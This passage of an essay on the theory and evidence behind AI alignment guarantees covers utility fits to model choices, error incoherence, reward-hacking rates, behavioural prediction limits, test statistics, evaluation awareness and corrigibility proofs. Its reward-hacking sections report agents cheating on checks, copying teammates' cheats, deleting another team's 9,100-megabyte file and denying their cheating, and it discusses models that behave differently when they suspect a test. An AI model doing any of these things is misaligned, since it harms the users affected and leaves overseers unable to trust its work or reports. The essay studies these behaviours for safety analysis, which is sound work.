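The argument gives better evidence of a danger than of where the limit should be. If the harmful point can't be located, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit falls before or after it. Step 2 is also a judgement about a distribution that, by the paper's own account, nobody can observe. People can often recognise failure without a formula for success. A developer who watches the winning boat go in circles can remove the loop and search again. This remedy doesn't work if the failure is hard to see or impossible to undo, which are the cases that concern Maier and colleagues most.

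Experiments show that people's choices systematically violate the axioms that guarantee a utility function exists. What a developer wants may therefore not be a fixed objective either, which is a problem for any attempt to write down the right one.

### Evidence that models have coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented pairs in both orders, repeated the questions and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

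If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can represent them. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%.

The researchers then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The model predicts that x beats y with probability

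P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 1, x should win about 76% of the time. The larger the language model, the better such utilities predicted its choices.

Other results supported the same conclusion. Larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also use a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and the predictions were better for larger models. This suggests that the ranking is present inside the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses the ranking to act.

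An AI system can have coherent preferences without having a fixed, measurable objective. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which weights a reward n months away by 1/(1 + kn) for some constant k. If k were 0.1, the model would choose $1,000 today over $1,500 in a year, but $1,500 in six years over $1,000 in five, so its choice would reverse as the dates approached. If the same curve applied to an endless stream of rewards, the weights would add up to infinity, and a finite record of the rewards would not limit the total the way it does under ordinary exponential discounting.

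The outcomes being ranked are also described in sentences. A model may consistently rank "AIs gain the legal right to own property" against other outcomes, but for its objective to be strictly measurable, a program must be able to compute, from what happens in the world, whether AIs have gained that right.

### Evidence of instability

Researchers have also used surveys to find out which cultures' values a model shares. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind these surveys: that the answers reflect the model rather than the design of the questions, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on more, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's point of view. It concludes that the surveys have serious limitations and need systematic checks.

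The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first 80% of the time. A survey with one fixed order would show a strong preference, while averaging over both orders would give 50%, which would be recorded as indifference. Averaging is a reasonable way to look for an underlying preference, but when a user asks a question only once, the order still affects the answer.

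Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance from the model's average result to the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a coding agent's program passes a test in 70% of runs, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.7, so bias² is 0.09, variance is 0.21 and the error is their sum, 0.30. Error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%. An agent that fails every time has an error-incoherence of zero because its results don't vary.

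Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included answering science questions, fixing real software and answering questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Difficult questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much less consistent. In one example, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run to a question about being disconnected.

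Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Increasing the transformers' size reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

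This measure rises with accuracy simply because of how it is calculated. If a program passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is exactly p. An agent that improved from 10% to 90% on every test would become nine times as "incoherent". This effect can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, because their accuracy was similar.

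A system with high variance may still have a goal, just as a chess player who blunders at random may still be trying to win. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined targets, and they expect consistent errors to dominate when developers train a capable model on the wrong objective. Their results therefore don't contradict the worry about Goodhart's law.

These results also don't contradict *Utility Engineering*, in which models chose between described outcomes with a one-letter answer. A model may rank outcomes consistently when it answers at once and still reach different conclusions after thousands of tokens of reasoning. Averaging three runs of the coding agent above would reduce variance from 0.21 to 0.07 and error-incoherence from 70% to 44%. But averaging can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

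### What cheating reveals about goals

Reward hacking means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

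These rates show that some models' training and testing leave a large gap between what an agent does and what its user wants, but they don't show what goal, if any, the agent has. An average of 40% could come from an agent that always cheats in 10 of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or from one that cheats in 40% of the runs of every scenario. The first agent follows a consistent rule that depends on the scenario, whereas the second acts more as if it chose at random, with a 40% chance of cheating in each run.

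Cheating can also have several causes. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may have learned a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests as "skip", without reasoning about rewards. And a reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

Agents also cheat by imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which is harder to explain as an attempt to get work accepted. The habit carried over to new tasks that started with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen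 none.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers attribute the behaviour to training techniques. Asking the models about it was of limited use, because they often failed to acknowledge that they were cheating and, when a user challenged them, said it was wrong less than half the time.

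A model's apparent goal can also change with the setting. The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat. After further training with human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. A single goal could explain both behaviours only if it distinguished between conversation and programming.

Cheating is difficult to measure because human and AI judges can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable score for the planted exploits, but the score measures behaviour and doesn't identify the agent's goal.

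### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of asking whether a system *has* a goal, one can ask how well a goal predicts what it does. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2024, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a candidate utility function.
2. Imagine a range of agents that favour high utility to different degrees, from choosing at random to always choosing the best action, and that are otherwise as random as possible.
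3. Find the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system's choices, and calculate how much better it predicts them than a guess that treats all actions as equally likely.

Suppose a robot mouse chooses between two doors, and cheese is equally likely to be behind either. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the score for the goal "reach the cheese" is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

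A mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time and scores zero for the goal "find the cheese", but it scores 1 bit for the goal "be on the left".

The left-going mouse shows why the choice of candidate goals matters. If any goal is allowed, every deterministic machine gets a perfect score for some goal. For example, a machine that prints 010101 forever perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards printing exactly those digits. Saying that a system has an objective is therefore informative only if the objective is much simpler than a list of what the system does, or if it predicts behaviour in situations other than those used to choose it.

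### What behaviour cannot reveal

A system's perfect score in familiar situations doesn't determine what it will do in new ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer about behaviour in new situations. They assume that an AI maximises expected utility according to some causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's decisions in training. The observer sees the AI's decisions and their results but not the model.

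One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In simplified form, there are five equally common kinds of patient, and nobody can tell them apart directly. Two kinds naturally have a certain blood pressure. With that blood pressure, treatment A works for both and treatment B for only one. The other three kinds naturally have a different blood pressure. If doctors give every patient an additional drug that produces the first blood pressure, which treatment will the AI choose?

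The training data don't show how the other three kinds of patient respond at the new blood pressure. The AI might believe that only A works for them, which would make A better by (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8, or that only B does, which would make A worse by (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done and seen, so the observer can't predict its choice, even knowing the AI's goal exactly.

An unknown goal makes prediction harder. Suppose the AI pursues its own concept of health, which agrees with a good medical test result at least 90% of the time. The bounds on A's advantage then widen from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.64, 0.82]. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's concept relates to the test, the advantage could be anything from −1 to 1, and behaviour in training doesn't rule out either treatment.

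Bellot and colleagues also prove that if an AI learns that part of its environment has changed in some unspecified way, an observer can't rule out any decision the AI might make. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions, for the same reason that moving the coin helps with the game-playing agent. These results concern only behaviour, so evidence from inside the network could narrow the range further.

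### What a theorem loses

Norton's distinction between approximation and idealisation applies to objectives too. A utility function fitted to a model's choices approximately describes that model. A perfect maximiser of the same function is an idealisation, which is a different system, and a theorem about what every maximiser does applies to that system but not necessarily to the model.

If a utility function correctly predicts 60% of a model's free choices, and its mistakes are independent, it predicts ten choices in a row correctly only about 0.6% of the time. Even a description that is right 999 times out of 1,000 may not be enough for a safety guarantee, because it can be wrong about the one action that matters, such as opening the safe. An agent can also come very close to the highest possible average score while occasionally doing the worst thing available, because rare actions have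 little effect on an average.

Some theorems, such as Leike and Hutter's results on near-optimal agents, can still hold here because they allow a margin of error. But applying them to a trained model requires showing that the model stays within that margin for a specified reward, and a good fit to its past choices doesn't show this.

Theorems about an external judge function still hold if a trained system has no fixed, measurable objective, because the tester supplies the objective. The proof that no verifier can check every model for alignment depends only on whether the judge accepts each output. The judge can accept or reject every answer from a program that copies its answers from a list, even though that program has no goal in any useful sense.

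## What guarantees remain when certainty is given up?

The impossibility proofs rule out a checker that gives the right verdict on every system. Developers can still get a checker that is right about most systems, a measured limit on how often a system fails, or a proof that covers one system for a limited range of inputs or steps. Each of these leaves out something a developer may care about.

### Deciding halting for almost every program

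Although no program can decide halting for all Turing machines, a very simple one can decide it for almost all machines of one common type. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) consider machines whose tape has a left end and extends forever to the right. If the head moves left from the first square, it falls off the tape, and the computation stops without reaching the halting state.

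Their method runs a machine until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state. For a machine with n states, this takes at most n steps. If the machine halts or falls off before repeating a state, the method gives the right verdict; otherwise, it gives none. As n grows, the share of n-state machines that receive a verdict approaches 100%.

The proof treats a randomly chosen table of rules as a series of coin tosses. When a machine enters a state for the first time, nothing it has done so far depended on that state's rules, so its head is equally likely to move left or right. Half of all machines fall off the tape on the first step, and about five eighths within three steps. George Pólya showed in 1921 that a random walk like this eventually reaches the edge with probability 1. A machine with many states usually reaches the edge before it enters any state twice.

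The undecided share shrinks slowly, at roughly 0.8 divided by the fourth root of n, from about 15% for machines with 1,000 states to 3% for machines with a million. Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that no method can make it shrink exponentially. Any program T with m states can be copied into a larger machine by adding states that it never enters. The n-state copies made this way are at least 1/(4n + 4)²ᵐ of all n-state machines, a share that falls only as a power of n. If the undecided share fell exponentially, the method would eventually decide some copy of T, so we could determine whether T halts by trying larger and larger copies.

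The result also depends on the tape having an edge. If the tape extends forever in both directions, the head cannot fall off. Among machines with such a tape, Hamkins and Miasnikov can settle only those in which no rule leads to the halting state. These make up (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ of all n-state machines, which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether any method can settle a majority.

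The meaning of "almost all" depends on how one counts programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that if every text file counted as a C++ program, almost every program would contain a syntax error and do nothing. A question can also be easy to answer for nearly all inputs and still be undecidable. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a question about whole numbers almost decidable if a program can answer it on a decidable set that includes nearly all numbers. One example is "Is this number 10ᵏ for some k such that program k halts?" The answer "no" is right for at least 999,999,990 of the first billion numbers, but a program that answered every case correctly would solve the halting problem.

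Developers select AI systems for doing something useful rather than choosing their rules at random, and a machine that falls off its tape after three steps does nothing useful. Someone trying to get a harmful program past a checker will also use one of the programs the checker can't decide, however small their share is.

### Must language models hallucinate?

In 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that language models will hallucinate, or give false answers, on infinitely many inputs. Journalists cited the proof to explain why nobody can stop hallucinations. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the theorem and then argues that it has no practical importance.

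In their framework, a language model is any program that gives one answer to each question. Every question has at least one acceptable answer, and any other answer is a hallucination. The proof works as follows:

1. List all possible models and all possible questions.
2. For question number i, take the first string that none of the first i models would give as an answer.
3. Let this string be the only acceptable answer to question i.

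Model 21 is then wrong about question 21 and every later question, and similarly for every other model.

The proof defines "truth" solely to make the models wrong, and it doesn't accept "I don't know" as an answer. If that answer were always acceptable, a model that always gave it would never hallucinate. The theorem shows that some possible set of correct answers makes every model wrong, but it doesn't show that the facts people ask about do.

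A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n starts at 1. Questions from number 21 onwards then make up less than one in a million of those asked, so a model that is right about only the first 20 questions would almost never give a wrong answer in practice.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method can make the hallucination rate as low as desired, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. The training examples must all be correct and come from the same distribution as users' questions. The method memorises every example and gives an empty answer to any question it hasn't seen. With enough examples, it will have seen all the common questions, and the rest hardly ever come up.

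Suppose questions use 27 characters (the alphabet and a space) and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. To be 99% sure of a hallucination rate below 1%, the proof's formula requires more than 10³⁴ examples. A cleverer method wouldn't avoid exponential growth in the worst case, because if the correct answers follow no pattern, examples give no information about unseen questions. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, for any training method and any fixed number of examples, there are correct answers and a distribution of questions for which the method is wrong at least half the time on average.

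They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not computability. That seems right, but their positive theorem doesn't show that hallucinations are easy to avoid, because real training data contain errors and real users ask new kinds of questions. A low average rate of hallucination is also little protection against an attacker, who can look for questions the model gets wrong and ask only those.

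### What a million clean tests show

Developers can measure a failure rate without knowing how a system works. If the system fails each independent test with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

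A rate of 3 in a million still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To show that a billion uses would cause fewer than one failure on average, a developer would need three billion clean tests, which is more tests than uses. Any failures during testing raise the limit:

| Failures in a million tests | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
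| 0 | 3.0 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 in a million | 4,700 |
| 5 | 10.5 in a million | 10,500 |

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that counting failures may underestimate the damage, since an agent that can copy itself could spread one failure to many other systems.

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. A million tests made by rewording 1,000 prompts may reveal little more than 1,000 tests would, and 1,000 clean tests show only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Choosing a model because it passed also undermines the rule. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, each of which fails 3 times in a million. Each has a 5% chance of passing a million tests, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the developer releases a model that passed and reports only its results, the claimed confidence is wrong.

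Tests also don't show what a machine will do after they end. If T halts after a billion steps, and a million copies of the button machine each run for a million steps, none of them will press the button.

Rare but dangerous situations need their own tests. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they roughly agree about a list of objectives. He concludes that when there are many possible situations, a limited number of samples will systematically miss the rare ones in which a mistake is dangerous. He recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

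The rule of three shows how much targeted testing can help. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about making explosives. A million randomly chosen tests would include about 100 such conversations, and 100 clean results would show only that the failure rate in conversations about explosives is below 3%. A million clean tests on explosives alone would lower that limit to 3 in a million. Failures of this kind would then occur in fewer than 3 in 10 billion conversations overall. But testers can target only the dangers they have thought of.

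### When the model suspects a test

The most serious problem is that tests may differ from real use, and a model may notice the difference. For example, a model might consider the possibility that it is being evaluated in 96% of its tests.

A model that considers that it might be in an evaluation may still behave the same way in use. But applying the rule of three requires evidence that it does, because a model that misbehaved only when it was confident that nobody was testing it could pass any number of tests. Suppose a developer ran a million tests without a failure and counted only the 4% in which the model didn't consider that it might be in an evaluation. Those 40,000 tests would put an upper bound on the failure rate of 75 in a million, or 75,000 failures in a billion uses. Even this bound assumes that the 40,000 tests are typical of real use.

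Records of real use don't have this problem, but any failures in them have already affected someone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which a second AI system monitors an agent's actions and reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. It also reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

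### A guarantee for a limited number of steps

A proof can cover cases that no test has tried. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, seeks such a proof for corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. In the simplest version, an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

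1. waiting for approval,
2. keeping the off switch working,
3. telling the truth,
4. avoiding irreversible effects,
5. doing its task.

The weights are far enough apart that gains on the later scores can't compensate for failing to wait. For example, suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. The first score is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so waiting gains 14 over acting on that score. Waiting can lose at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, a total of 13. An assistant that maximises the sum will therefore always wait.

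Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and to an agent that has learned the scores imperfectly or plans imperfectly. The probability of a failure within T rounds is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where ε measures the errors, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the discount on future scores. Nayebi's informal summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes this as linear rather than exponential. The bound is linear in the errors, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

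The theorem also requires the discount factor γ to be below 1/9. The safety margin for avoiding irreversible effects must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, but it is at most the fourth weight, and the first four weights add up to more than four times the fourth. Nayebi gives a looser limit of up to 1/3 and suggests clipping rewards when γ is higher, but the condition as stated requires the lower limit. Even at γ = 1/9, the sum in brackets is about 436 million for ten rounds, so the bound is informative only if the errors are extremely small. The real risk may be far lower than the bound.

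A commenter on the summary worried that an agent with strict priorities might consider only the first one, because there is nearly always some tiny improvement to make on it. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores are tests of a single step, and waiting fully satisfies the first. The commenter agreed that this works mathematically, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI system that is so short-sighted about its safety scores.

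These theorems don't cover an agent whose values an attacker has replaced. Nayebi uses a version of the button machine to prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. According to his theorem for a limited number of steps, H, however, a randomised program can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero.

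The proof doesn't establish this. Its procedure runs the agent many times, estimates how often violations occur, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimate is below 1/4. An agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass.

A fast test for whether an agent's chance of misbehaving is exactly zero is unlikely to exist. Consider an agent that picks random true-or-false values for the 100 variables in a logical formula, and misbehaves if they make the formula true. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when no values satisfy the formula, so a fast test for zero would solve an NP-complete problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. If only one combination satisfies the formula, the agent misbehaves on average once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, and no realistic number of tests would reveal it. Over a limited horizon, sampling gives the same kind of guarantee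 as the rule of three, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

### Proofs about particular software

Some ordinary software comes with a stronger guarantee. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which people accept because they can prove that it puts every list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly.

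Many proofs cover only a limited range of inputs. For example, a developer might prove that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof would cover inputs chosen by an attacker as well as those from typical users. Even if the limit were 100 bits, there would be about 10³⁰ inputs of that length, far too many to test one by one.

The proof doesn't cover longer inputs or mistakes other than memory errors, so the library could give a wrong answer on every input without contradicting the proof. Memory errors have an exact definition, which makes them much easier to rule out than harm. Proofs about conventional code don't cover neural networks, but they could make an AI system safer indirectly, for example by ruling out some bugs in the software that confines it.

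### Agarwal's trade-off

For AI systems, Agarwal argues that any method of certification must give up one of three properties. A method is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. Each pair is achievable:

| Properties kept | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers for small neural networks | May take exponential time |
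| Sound and tractable | Calculating bounds on a network's outputs | Rejects some aligned systems |
| Complete and tractable | Certifying everything | Certifies misaligned systems |

The first of Agarwal's two theorems says that a sound and complete method can't be tractable. It relies on the NP-completeness of checking neural networks and, for systems that can run any program, on Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-completeness argument applies to them, and that argument assumes that P and NP are different. The theorem is enough to rule out having all three properties at once. However, it is too broad because it covers every non-trivial alignment property, and some are easy to check in an ordinary feed-forward network. For example, we can check whether a network gives an acceptable answer to one particular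 question by running it on that question.

Under the second theorem, a sound and tractable method can't be complete, even if P equals NP. A tractable method can make only a limited number of queries, and an aligned and a misaligned system might respond identically to all of them. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 if its input x is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, where x and θ lie between 0 and 1. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically unless x falls between them.

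But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, including θ, so the verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05. Even without access to θ, it could ask about x = 0.05, and the answer would distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. Agarwal's lower bound on the number of missed systems avoids this problem only by letting an adversary set the standard for alignment after the verifier has chosen its questions. The second theorem therefore applies to testers who see only a system's answers and can't ask about the right cases, but not to methods that read the weights.

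Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. Its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method called interval bound propagation calculates the range of possible values at each layer from the range at the layer before. It certified regions covering up to 49% of this square of inputs but failed at 64% and above. For the whole square, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002.

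Agarwal attributes this gap to the second theorem, but the method itself is a simpler explanation. Interval bound propagation ignores how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method finds that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. An exact check of this network would be easy. Each of the 32 hidden units switches on or off along a line, and these lines divide the plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so a computer could find the lowest output in every region almost instantly.

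Incompleteness may also be less limiting than the trade-off suggests. A developer needs only one useful system that passes a sound check, even if the check fails to recognise other aligned systems. The developer can also design that system to be easy to check. The trade-off theorem doesn't establish how useful such systems can be, which is the important question.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, published in November 2026, cites Agarwal to support its claim that alignment isn't solvable. It accepts that the results are worst-case, but argues that a general guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases too. This argument confuses two kinds of worst case. A guarantee about one system must hold for the most difficult *input* that system could receive, whereas the hardness theorems concern the most difficult *system* a verifier could receive, which developers can choose not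 to build.

The paper's objection to proofs about particular systems is stronger. Such a proof depends on a specification and a model of the world, and either may be wrong. A proof about software has to assume that the chip follows its published rules, an assumption engineers can test. A proof that an assistant never harms anyone would need an accurate model of how people respond to what it tells them.
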